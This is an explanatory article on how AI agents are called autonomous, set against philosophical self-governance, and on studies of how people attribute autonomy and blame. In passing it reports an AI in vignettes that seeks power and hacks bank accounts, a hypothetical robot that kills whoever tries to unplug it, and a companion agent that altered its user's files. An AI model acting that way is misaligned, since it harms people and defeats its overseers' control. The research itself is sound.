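# Perceived and genuine autonomy in AI agents

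## What does it mean to call an AI agent autonomous?

An AI agent is a computer system, built around an AI model, that takes actions to pursue a goal. It may search the web, edit files or send messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Engineers, companies and journalists commonly call such systems autonomous, usually meaning that they work without human help. Philosophers use the word in a more demanding sense. They call a person autonomous when she governs herself, guiding her actions by aims or standards that are in some sense her own.

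Because "autonomous" can mean either working alone or governing itself, someone who hears that an agent works alone may assume that it governs itself. Perceived autonomy is the autonomy that people attribute to a system in what they believe or say about it, or in how they treat it. Genuine autonomy is the autonomy a system has because it meets the conditions of the correct account of autonomy, whatever that account is. Philosophers disagree about which account is correct, and it is disputed whether any current AI agent would satisfy it.

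### What an AI agent is

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Because a model only produces text, developers turn it into an agent by adding software that carries out the actions specified in the model's text, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, calls this software the harness and describes the agent's cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

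In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defined an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal gives the loop a stopping condition. On each pass, the model receives the record of earlier steps, which serves as short-term memory, and developers can add long-term memory with additional tools.

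For example, a developer might leave a coding agent running overnight. At six in the evening, she asks it to find and fix a fault that shows some customers the wrong date on their invoices, without breaking the project's tests, and goes home. The model first requests a search of the code for anything that handles dates. The harness runs the search and returns the matches. The model then requests an edit to one file and a run of the tests. Four tests fail, the error messages go into the record, and the model requests a different edit. By three in the morning, the tests pass, the agent has written a summary of its changes, and the loop stops.

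Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research literature and found that the term "agent" still lacks a widely accepted definition. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which defines them as systems where LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's definition concerns whether the model or a fixed script picks the next step, which is more modest than the self-government its wording suggests. Neither definition settles where the agent's goals come from. Willison considered specifying that a user sets the goal but decided against it because one model now often sets the goal for another.

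### Agency, operational independence and self-governance

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) attribute agency to any system that can form an intention to act and carry it out. They acknowledge that some people deny that artificial systems have true intentions, and they use "intention" broadly to mean whatever provides the impetus to act. In this sense, the overnight coding agent has agency, and it gains more if the developer gives it more tools.

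Engineers usually call an agent "autonomous" when it is operationally independent, meaning that it works for some time without human intervention. Feng and colleagues distinguish this from agency with two examples. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may run in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency than the calculator agent but less autonomy.

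Running without intervention is a weak test of autonomy, though. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help while it runs, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, therefore added the condition that the course of action must take shape while the program runs, in response to its surroundings. They imagined a share-trading program that finds two companies tied for best. One version asks its user which shares to buy, while another breaks the tie by a coded rule or a random number. The second version is more autonomous. The coding agent meets this condition too, since the file it edits next depends on which tests have just failed.

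Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, runs alone. The median stretch of work, from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across releases of new models, Anthropic inferred that better models were only part of the cause. Users' behavior had also changed. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something went wrong.

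Anthropic concluded that autonomy, in this sense, arises from a deployment and is not a fixed property of a model. It depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises. Operational independence therefore depends partly on what people do, but not on what they think. A colleague who believes that the coding agent worked alone all night is mistaken if the developer was approving its edits from her phone.

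Self-governance is directing one's conduct by aims or standards that are in some sense one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) distinguishes it from agency. People who are addicted or brainwashed still act, but philosophers treat them as standard examples of people who fail to govern themselves. Philosophers disagree about what such people lack. Candidates include harmony between a person's motives and her own point of view, responsiveness to reasons, the ability to reason about one's motives, and freedom from outside causes.

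Willison defines an agent in terms of tools in a loop, and adds that human beings form their own goals and intentions and that AI agents "can do nothing of the sort". He may be right, but that definition doesn't settle whether an agent can form its own goals and intentions.

### From self-ruling cities to machines

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). The philosopher Gransche recounts in *Normgiving Technology?* that in antiquity autonomy belonged to states, which were autonomous when they made their own laws, free of foreign domination and of tyranny at home. An individual citizen is not autonomous in this sense, since she can keep or break the law but cannot make it.

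In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant extended the word to persons. He held that a rational being acts on maxims, or principles of conduct, and ought to reject any maxim that could not hold as a law for everyone. A will that does this is subject to the moral law and can also regard itself as the author of that law. Autonomy for Kant therefore means giving oneself the moral law, and it has little to do with doing as one pleases. Much of the later philosophy of personal autonomy keeps the idea of self-rule but ties it less closely to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a person might govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong.

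Gransche points out that in this tradition a self-given law need not be self-invented. People take most of their rules and goals from their society, and they remain autonomous because they can acknowledge some of these as binding and reject others. So the coding agent does not lack self-governance merely because somebody else gave it the task. Employees also govern themselves while doing assigned work. It is harder to say whether anything in the agent corresponds to the employee's accepting the task. Gransche thinks nothing does, because a technical system can represent a rule and adjust its processing to it, but cannot acknowledge or refuse the rule as binding on itself.

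Engineers came to the word "autonomy" through automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working on remotely operated undersea machines, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer does the whole job if it "decides" the job should be done, and tells the human only if it decides he should know. Gransche notes that later writers cite this as a scale of autonomy, although its title mentions only automation.

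Engineering standards don't share one definition either. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, lists several. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for unmanned systems defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan and act to achieve goals assigned by human operators or another system. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, a system is autonomous only if it can modify its goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention. The coding agent meets the American definition, but to meet the international one it would have to be able to drop the invoice dates and take up something else without being told to, and a developer would probably treat such a change as a bug.

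### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. They sort current agents into five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to the coding agent.

| Level | User's role | How the coding agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer plans and drives the repair; the agent offers help when she calls on it |
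| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work on parts of the repair; the developer can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the repair, and asks the developer for preferences and direction along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the developer only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password, or wants sign-off on a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The developer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other means of control |

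The overnight agent belongs at level 4 if it would have waited until morning for permission to touch the live invoicing system, and at level 5 if it had no way to ask. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and computing environment constant across all five levels. This is central to their argument that developers choose the level and need not raise it as models become more capable. For example, developers may require a strong model to consult its user before every action but let a weak one run unattended on simple work.

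The proposed method for finding an agent's level is called "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the agent counts as level 5. Otherwise, the tester runs the tasks again with the kind of help allowed at level 4, such as granting approvals, then moves to level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level therefore reflects the least human involvement it needs to reach that threshold. This measure separates design from capability less cleanly than the definition does. It can give the same level to an agent that misses the threshold because its developers made it stop for approval and one that is not good enough to finish alone.

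The scale is useful for deciding how closely somebody must watch an agent, but it does not measure where the agent's aims come from. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so even a level 5 agent starts from an outside request. The levels do not depend on whether the agent could question that request or has any standard of its own for judging it. The scale also seems a poor measure of self-governance, because the developer can move her agent from level 5 to level 4 by requiring approval for certain commands. That change in settings seems unlikely to alter whether the agent's aims are its own, just as an employee does not lose her values when her manager starts countersigning her purchases.

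Another recent proposal, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), ties autonomy to authority rather than involvement. Under this definition, an agent is autonomous only when no principal, meaning a person or system on whose behalf it acts, keeps authority over its behaviour. Formally, the agent is autonomous when J<sub>t</sub>, the mandate in force at time t, is empty. Its goals may come from anywhere, including training or a complete handover by someone else. Operational self-sufficiency is a separate property that describes how an agent behaves, and an agent may have it with or without a mandate.

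By this definition, the overnight coding agent is not autonomous, however long it runs, because the developer keeps her authority over it while she sleeps. An identical agent would be autonomous if everyone had given up authority over it. This definition is closer to the ancient political meaning of autonomy, freedom from an outside ruler, than to self-governance as philosophers of personal autonomy understand it, because an agent free from outside authority does not necessarily govern itself.

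### Ceded control and a life of one's own

The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that public debate about AI tends to mix. A system has the milder kind when people hand it significant control within some domain, as with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. An agent has full autonomy when it can arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes "weak" autonomy, which is choosing the means to goals that others supply, from "strong" autonomy, which includes setting one's own goals and values.

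People can cede control over life and death even to a machine with the lower grade of autonomy, such as the Uber test car that Wheeler describes, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had left the car without automatic emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make it drive erratically. Wheeler holds that the car cannot bear the blame because it has only the lower grade of autonomy, and he looks for responsibility among the company, the engineers and the safety driver.

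Wheeler sees the two kinds as related. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, he understands autonomy as a matter of degree. It grows as a system's own history shapes its behaviour, as its controlling mechanisms arise within it instead of coming from a designer, and as it becomes able to reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Full autonomy would lie at the far end of this scale and also require a life-plan. Gransche rejects this continuity. For him, human and technical autonomy share only a name, and a machine that picks a route by given criteria "decides" only in a metaphorical sense. Even on Wheeler's view, an agent does not become more self-governing just by running unattended for longer. None of Boden's dimensions is the time a system spends without supervision, so an agent could climb all five of Feng's levels without advancing on any of them.

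The coding agent is clearly autonomous in the milder sense, because for nine hours the developer gave it control over which files to open, which repair to try and when to stop. We can't tell from the night's work whether it has any autonomy in the fuller sense. The agent did not choose to care about invoice dates, and the transcript shows no life plan, but a self-governing programmer on a night shift might have produced much the same transcript.

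Gransche suggests that a truly autonomous car would have to be able to announce that it did not want to go to Munich today and was taking a break. Such a refusal would not prove that an agent is autonomous, because a model may decline a task by following a rule that its developers trained into it. One would still need to know what makes a plan or a refusal the agent's own. Wheeler raises that question and says that an answer presumably requires an account of the self.

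### The dispute over the word

Johnson and Verdicchio argued in 2017, before anyone was building agents on large language models, that the word "autonomy" misleads people outside AI research. AI researchers use it as a metaphor for several sorts of computation, they wrote, but non-experts who hear that a machine has autonomy imagine that it has free will and interests of its own, and conclude that programming won't be enough to control it. They also argued that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who design, fund, launch and monitor them, a problem they called "sociotechnical blindness". For example, they criticized a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which a chess-playing robot kills the person trying to unplug it. They replied that such a robot would need sensors, limbs and software fit for killing, and that somebody would have had to put them there.

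Johnson and Verdicchio's reassurance about limits has held up less well than their complaint about language. They pointed out that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will never fly, because its hardware and program limit what it can do. A coding agent has limits too, but they rule out very little if it can run arbitrary commands on a machine with an internet connection. Their point about hidden people still holds, since someone chose the overnight agent's permissions and wrote its task before going home. Their claims about what non-experts infer from the word "autonomous" need separate evidence, because they argued from published writing about AI and not from surveys of the public.

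Some engineers share the worry. SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, has discouraged the term "autonomous" since its first edition in 2014. George Nicols, a Toyota engineer involved with the standard, explained in Mobility Engineering Technology that the term suggests vehicles make their own decisions, "almost like a self-governance", when they actually follow an algorithm. The philosopher Fabio Tollon argues in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* that even the engineering sense of the term misdescribes how developers build these systems, and that the moral sense brings the unresolved debate about free will into discussions of machines.

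Gransche agrees that applying the word "autonomous" to machines causes confusion, but he does not call the technical use incorrect. Kant's own use began as a transfer from states to persons, so anyone who cites Kant to correct the phrase "autonomous robots" could be corrected in turn by someone citing Herodotus, in whose time autonomy was political. Gransche proposes that speakers instead distinguish between operational autonomy (choosing and using means), strategic autonomy (choosing the way to a given end) and normative autonomy (setting or rejecting the ends themselves). He thinks people can delegate operational and strategic autonomy to machines, but not normative autonomy.

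This is a good answer to anyone who objects that the technical use misuses language. It does not answer Johnson and Verdicchio, who object that people accept the word in its technical sense and then draw conclusions that follow only from the other sense. Gransche himself still calls normative autonomy the only literal kind.

Suppose the developer tells a colleague the next morning that the agent worked autonomously all night. She may mean that it ran without help, which the colleague could disprove from the session log if, for instance, someone on the night shift had approved a dozen of its commands. But she may mean that the agent governed itself, and two people could agree on every line of the log and still disagree about whether that is true. What could make a claim of this second kind right or wrong?

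## What leads people to see an AI agent as autonomous?

People often respond to AI agents as if the agents governed themselves, whether or not any do. The response can be a belief, a way of talking or a way of treating the agent, and a person may show one without the others. Suppose a customer gets the wrong invoice because of the coding agent's repair. One colleague believes the agent weighed the risk and took it. Another says the agent "decided" to skip a check, but would readily restate this as a fact about software. A third has no view about machine minds, but directs her complaint at the agent and forgets the developer who gave it the job.

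Researchers have studied all of these responses, often by describing an AI system to people and asking them to rate it. This research can show which features make an agent seem autonomous, but not whether the agent is autonomous, because it measures people's responses and doesn't test the agent against an account of what autonomy requires.

### What a description of autonomy brings with it

Johnson and Verdicchio feared that non-experts who hear the word "autonomous" think of free will. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence on this from pilot studies with US adults. When 124 people defined autonomy in their own words, their answers centred on independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Another 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with the term, and the core set included free will, self-control,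 changing one's goals and making one's own choices.

This is much closer to self-governance than to running overnight without help, so Johnson and Verdicchio seem to have been right about what the word suggests to people. But people don't necessarily hear all of this when an engineer calls a machine autonomous. Someone can know a strict sense of a word and still recognize a looser one, as buyers of smart thermostats do with "smart".

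The main experiments tested what else people believe about an AI once they accept that it is autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues invented Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information. In the first experiment, 254 people read one of two descriptions of it. In one, Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted independently of others. When a breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations to read about wind and heat, and went on reading about the world for a long time. In the other, Corion could not turn itself on, and it stayed off through the breeze until it had a new calculation to do. Everyone then read the same story about a workday when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

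Participants rated Corion's autonomy on scales from 0 to 100, with questions such as how far it could decide its own goals. The autonomous Corion averaged 75 and the other 12, which mostly shows that people had read the description. The ratings of sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, are more informative. They were about 30 points higher for the autonomous Corion, although its description concerned goals and independence rather than feelings. This difference is 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. People who read about the autonomous Corion also agreed somewhat more that AIs in general deserve respect and fairness, and that AI may harm people.

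People also infer autonomy from feelings, and more strongly than they infer feelings from autonomy. In the second experiment, 256 new participants read about Corion's feelings. In one version, Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while in the other it felt nothing. Reading that Corion had feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. This suggests that an agent may seem to govern itself partly because it seems to feel, which would matter for chatbots that express delight or hurt. However, the experiment tested a stronger cue, because participants were told that Corion had feelings, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the expression of them.

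In the third experiment, with 741 people, Pauketat and colleagues combined the descriptions, so that some participants read about a Corion that had feelings but could not act alone, and others read about one that could act alone but had no feelings. The effect of feelings on perceived autonomy was much smaller than before. Setting the other factors aside, the description of autonomy accounted for 73% of the variation in perceived autonomy, and the description of sentience for 5%. A fourth experiment, with 1,451 people, dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" and produced much the same pattern. People seem to rely on signs of feeling mainly when nobody has told them how independently the system acts, which is often the case for users of real agents.

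Across the four experiments, describing Corion as sentient had a larger average effect than describing it as autonomous, especially on how much of a mind people saw in it. Autonomy raised the perceived harmfulness of AI more consistently, though only slightly. It did so in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in one out of three. Describing Corion as autonomous never changed how much people supported bans on advanced AI.

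These experiments measured beliefs. The questions about respect and fairness came closer to measuring how people treat AIs, but participants only said what they thought AIs deserve and didn't have to do anything to or for Corion. Participants who rated the autonomous Corion highly were also not mistaken, because Corion is fictional and they had read a description of what it was like.

### Agency and blame

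People attribute less agency to systems that exist. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 975 US adults rated 26 entities, 14 of them AIs. Each participant saw 13 of the entities, presented with a name, an image and a two-sentence description. Two of the questions measured perceived agency on a scale from 0 to 100, asking how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more measured what psychologists call moral agency, asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for causing a bad outcome.

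All the AIs scored above inanimate objects on agency, but not by much. The highest score went to Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, which scored about the same as a chicken, the lowest-rated animal. The AIs did better on moral agency. Participants rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as highly as a chimpanzee, though below a corporation and an adult human. Cicero scored relatively low on this measure, despite leading on planning and self-control.

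So people's views about which machines should be held responsible for harm do not simply follow their views about which machines can plan and control themselves. Some of the difference may be due to how much harm each machine can do, since a car can kill somebody and Cicero can only betray them in a game of Diplomacy. The survey did not ask about autonomy itself. Its question about self-control is the closest to self-governance, and its question about plans concerns only agency.

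The format may also have contributed to the low scores. A photograph and two sentences give people far less to go on than an hour of watching an agent repair software. Ladak and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated ChatGPT's agency higher after seeing just three prompts with its replies. The answers also date from when agents like the overnight coder were still rare.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) examined blame by varying how much an AI decides for itself. Participants from the UK and the US read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In the low-agency version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In the medium version, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the high-agency version, the AI begins to seek power after dealing with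 the user, reasons that money would increase its influence, and decides on its own to hack.

Just over fifty people read each version. They rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100 on how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. The table gives the average ratings for causation and blame.

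| Version | Who chose the goal | Who chose the means | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | User | User | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium agency | User | AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High agency | AI | AI | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the means, participants saw it as the main cause of the loss and blamed it more than the user. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no difference, and the change in causal ratings was not statistically significant. The groups were too small to rule out a small effect, but the averages don't suggest a large one.

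This makes it harder to infer perceived self-governance from judgments of blame. Philosophers such as Gransche and Wheeler treat setting one's own ends as the big step toward self-governance, but Carro and Lagnado's participants responded to a smaller one, the choice of method. They also rated the user at 48 for causing a loss that, in the high-agency version, the user had never asked for.

The jump between the low and medium versions could come from the AI's greater freedom or from the change in the user, who goes from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. People generally see deliberate wrongdoers as stronger causes, so the user's rating might have fallen even if the AI had not changed. In a preliminary study, Carro and Lagnado asked 50 readers of the medium version to explain their ratings. About 26% of the responses mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% the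 breaking of a norm. Autonomy therefore seems to be one of several influences on the ratings.

Better evidence comes from a study in which the human and the AI swapped roles. When the AI told the human to hack the accounts and the human obeyed, participants rated the human above 80 for causing the loss. An AI that obeyed the same instruction from a human had scored 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse and an AI as more or less bound to comply. That would mean perceived autonomy affected the ratings, but this is an inference, because the questions did not ask how autonomous either party was.

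Blame also depended on whether the story mentioned a developer. One study added a developer who had skipped the safety tests. In the medium version, participants readily blamed the developer, rating them about as causal as the AI. They rated the user as less causal than when the story had no developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

Another study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. In the medium version, participants rated the tool higher than the model for causing the loss (78 versus 69). The user's rating fell to 25, about half of what it had been when the story presented the AI as a single system, even though the user's actions were the same.

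Blaming something is a way of treating it, but using a slider to assign blame for a fictional bank robbery is a mild form of blame, and nobody in these studies had to decide whom to sue. People who build agents and live with them for months have more at stake in how they treat those agents.

### A timer and an open choice

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Some now have agent features, including long-term memory, access to tools and the ability to message users first. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) studied how such companions work and how their builders see them. They began by reading the published code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects, without running any of them. Four were companions, four were assistants for tasks and information, one was both, and three were add-ons that supply memory or wake-ups to other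 systems. The assistants included OpenClaw, the framework behind many of the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

Companions and assistants share most of their components. A central one is the heartbeat, a timer that runs the model when the user has sent nothing. A language model produces text only when a program calls it, so a companion without a timer or similar trigger could never send the first message.

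In a companion called pulse, the heartbeat is a timer that runs even while the user has the app closed. When it goes off, the software prompts the model to choose exploration, creation, reaching out to the user, or rest. The model chooses by producing text, and the software saves a short note about the episode, even if the model chose rest. The software gives the model this note at later heartbeats. When the user returns after an afternoon away, the companion may tell her what it did in that time.

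When the user is away, an assistant called Sentient starts a process that merges duplicate records and resolves contradictions in what it has stored about the user. This is technically much like pulse, which also runs a model while the user is away and saves the result. But a user is more likely to credit pulse with a life of its own, because pulse uses that time to add to a story about itself.

The projects also differ in what can stop the model from sending an unrequested message. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat runs the model after a period of silence and sends its output to the user's phone unless the model produces a set marker that means "do nothing". A message that looks like a spontaneous thought may therefore be the default. The prompt for the companion Miru suggests that a long absence may be a sign of coldness, but the program checks whether the user has recently been active before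 it delivers anything. Miru also records the user's responses to earlier messages in its history of the relationship, so a rebuff could affect how it behaves days later. The user sees none of this in conversation and can't tell whether a companion's silence comes from the model or from a rule in the code.

Feng, Xiao and Shen found that, across the projects, code gives the model a chance to act and the model determines what to do with it. To find out how builders understand this, they interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they started.

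One participant, P10, had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school, but had not asked her agent to do anything about it. After a scheduled wake-up, the agent searched the school's website, and she was moved when she found out. The interviewers asked whether knowing that a program had triggered the behaviour would change how she felt. She said no, because "waking him up was programmed", while the search was "something he decided at that moment".

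P10 had set up the timed wake-ups herself, so her response can't be explained by her not knowing what triggered the agent. If her account of the setup is right, nobody had written an instruction to look up that school, and the search was determined only while the program ran. That would meet Johnson and Verdicchio's condition for machine autonomy in the engineering sense. She went further when she spoke of what the agent "wanted to do", and we can't tell from the settings she chose whether it wanted anything.

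Other participants had the impression without adopting the belief. P1 said that she knew AI has no consciousness, but that her agent still felt like a being with a soul. P2 wanted her companion to have an independent personality and accepted that it might be simulated. Feng, Xiao and Shen connect this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player takes this stance when she says that the computer wants her queen, even if she doesn't think it feels any desire.

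The interviews give the most detail on how people treated their agents. After P9 came to see her companion as a partner, she built it a "desire system", a file for wishes that it might never be able to fulfil. P10 went to great trouble to connect an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. P3 deleted many of the standing instructions she had written because the agent told her they were too controlling.

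The same women kept control of their agents. P6 let her agent order takeaway food but had it ask her for confirmation at the end. P1 restricted her agent to reading files after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. A builder can evidently treat an agent as autonomous in some respects but not others, for example by respecting its privacy while removing some of its permissions.

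Feng, Xiao and Shen conclude that perceived autonomy arises where a configuration leaves a choice open to the model. This is plausible and would explain why understanding the timer did not dispel the impression, but the evidence is weaker than their statement suggests. The participants were not users of the twelve projects chosen for their connection to the code study, and P10 is the only one quoted as distinguishing exactly between the wake-up and the choice. The researchers also recruited people who already had lasting relationships with their agents, so the sample would not have included someone who built the same timer and felt nothing. An experiment could give two groups the same companion and timer, with a fixed list of activities for one group and an open choice for the other, and compare how autonomous the companions seemed.

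### Does seeing the mechanism weaken the impression?

People may see a machine as autonomous partly because they don't understand how it works, and some evidence from robotics suggests that showing them the mechanism makes it seem less autonomous. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argues that robots are not our peers, describes what she labels "pilot results" in the lecture slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*. She reports that people found a transparent robot easier to understand, perceived it as less autonomous, and had a stronger sense that humans controlled it. Their tendency to see it as humanlike did not change.

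Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, including Bryson, described the pilot in a short conference report, *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (2024). Participants interacted with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and the researchers examined whether displaying its goals and behaviour changed how intelligent, humanlike and agentic it seemed. In their summary, they stress a different finding from Bryson's, that users may rate a robot as more agentic when it displays its goals.

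The two summaries may both be right despite their apparent contradiction, because agency and autonomy are different things. A screen that showed Pepper working through a plan to find and greet a person would make it obvious that the robot was pursuing a goal, and perhaps equally obvious that somebody had given it the goal. A viewer could then reasonably rate its agency higher and its autonomy lower. Mellmann and colleagues call their findings preliminary and offer the pilot as groundwork for a fuller experiment, so it would be unwise to rely much on either result.

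Other studies of transparency in robots have had mixed results. In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, people debated with a robot whether it is right to push one person off a footbridge to save several others. Extra information on a screen made the robot seem more competent but did not change how much warmth or mind people saw in it. In *Transparent robots*, a study of 276 children aged eight to ten, the children who learned from the robot that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities felt less close to it and trusted it less. P1 could have said much the same about her companion, but she still experienced it as a being with a soul.

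The Pepper pilot and the companion interviews can both be right, because the people in them learned different things. Pepper ran on a plan whose behaviours and priorities its developers had arranged in advance. Displaying the active goal in such a plan mostly explains why the robot did one thing rather than another. P10 knew what had activated her agent and which tools it could use, but not why the model had picked the school out of everything else she had ever mentioned. She could explain the agent's behaviour only as far as the search, so she located its decision there. Whether the lack of an explanation could ever make an agent autonomous, rather than only make it look so, is a separate question.

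The pilot and the interviews also collected different kinds of response. The pilot collected ratings of a robot that participants had just met, while the interviews recorded how people talk about companions they had lived with for three months to two years, and what they do for them. A person might well give her companion a modest score on a questionnaire and still build it an email account. The builders also had more reason than the pilot's participants to keep seeing the agent as autonomous, since several said its independence was part of what they valued in the relationship.

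A researcher could test the first explanation by showing P10 the text that the software had supplied to the model at that wake-up, including any stored note about the school, and then repeating the wake-up fifty times from the same starting point. Suppose the model searched for the school in 48 of the fifty runs, but never in repeat runs after the researcher deleted the note. If P10 then stopped saying that the agent had decided, her response would fit Bryson's account of Pepper, and her impression would have depended on what she couldn't explain. But she might look at all the runs and still say that the agent chose the school because it knew the school mattered to her.

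## Is the gap between perceived and genuine autonomy one of appearance and reality?

A straight stick half in water looks bent because light changes direction as it leaves the water. How the stick looks doesn't affect its shape. Anyone who believes it is bent is mistaken, and can find this out by pulling it from the water or laying a ruler against it. The stick still looks bent even to people who know why.

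The gap between perceived and genuine autonomy might be one between appearance and reality. An agent would either govern itself or not, whatever people thought, and its behaviour would sometimes mislead them. This view fits even the case of P1, who built a companion agent that felt to her like a being with a soul despite what she knew about AI.

But the comparison assumes that observers play no part in making an agent autonomous, which some accounts of autonomy deny. It also assumes that perceived autonomy is how an agent looks, although much of it is how people treat the agent.

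A square tabletop looks like some other shape from most chairs, but measuring it can show that it is square, because a square is by definition a figure with four equal sides and four right angles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* takes this point from the philosopher Crispin Wright, who used it to explain why shape does not depend on observers. A session log can similarly be used to check how independently an agent operated, but people disagree about what they would have to measure to check whether it governs itself.

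### Four other ways to be wrong

A forged banknote may match a real one exactly. Frankfurt (1988) writes in *On Bullshit* that the trouble with a counterfeit is "not what it is like, but how it was made". A shopkeeper who accepts the forgery has a false belief about its history. If the copy is good enough, she can't discover the mistake by studying the note and would have to trace its origin.

People apply this model to AI when they argue that an agent's aims can't be its own because they came from training. They could grant that the agent examines its aims as carefully as any human does and still call its autonomy fake. One difficulty, as Gransche noted, is that human aims have outside origins too. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) makes this reply to a philosopher who denies AI personhood because AI is programmed, pointing out that biology and society also "program" people. Under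 the definition in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, an investigator would still have to look beyond the agent's behaviour, but she would check who has authority over the agent now and could ignore where its goals came from.

A simulation reproduces the behaviour of something through a different process. The Sphex wasp seems to check for predators before it enters its nest, and an onlooker might credit it with caution. *Rethinking personhood and agency* cites it as a case of apparent intelligence that turned out to be a rigid, instinctive loop. Because the onlooker is wrong about the process, an experimenter can discover the mistake without knowing the wasp's history, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adjusts. Repeating P10's wake-up fifty times, with and without the stored note about the school, would be such an experiment.

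Some simulations, though, are real instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates adding two numbers really does add them, whereas a simulated storm gets nobody wet. If self-governance consists in comparing, endorsing and revising one's aims, then an agent that simulated all of this in enough detail might be governing itself. If self-governance also requires something the simulation leaves out, perhaps caring how things turn out, then the agent would not be genuinely autonomous.

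*Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit, 2005) gives the usual formula for colour, that a thing is red if, and only if, it would look red under normal conditions. Philosophers call such a property response-dependent, because a thing has it in virtue of how suitable observers respond to it under suitable conditions. People can still be wrong about colour. A driver who thinks her red car is brown under orange street lamps can discover the mistake by looking again in daylight or asking somebody else. Tomatoes in a dark cellar are still red, since they would look red in good light. But on this view, no measuring instrument could show that all normal observers, looking in good light, had got the colour of a tomato wrong.

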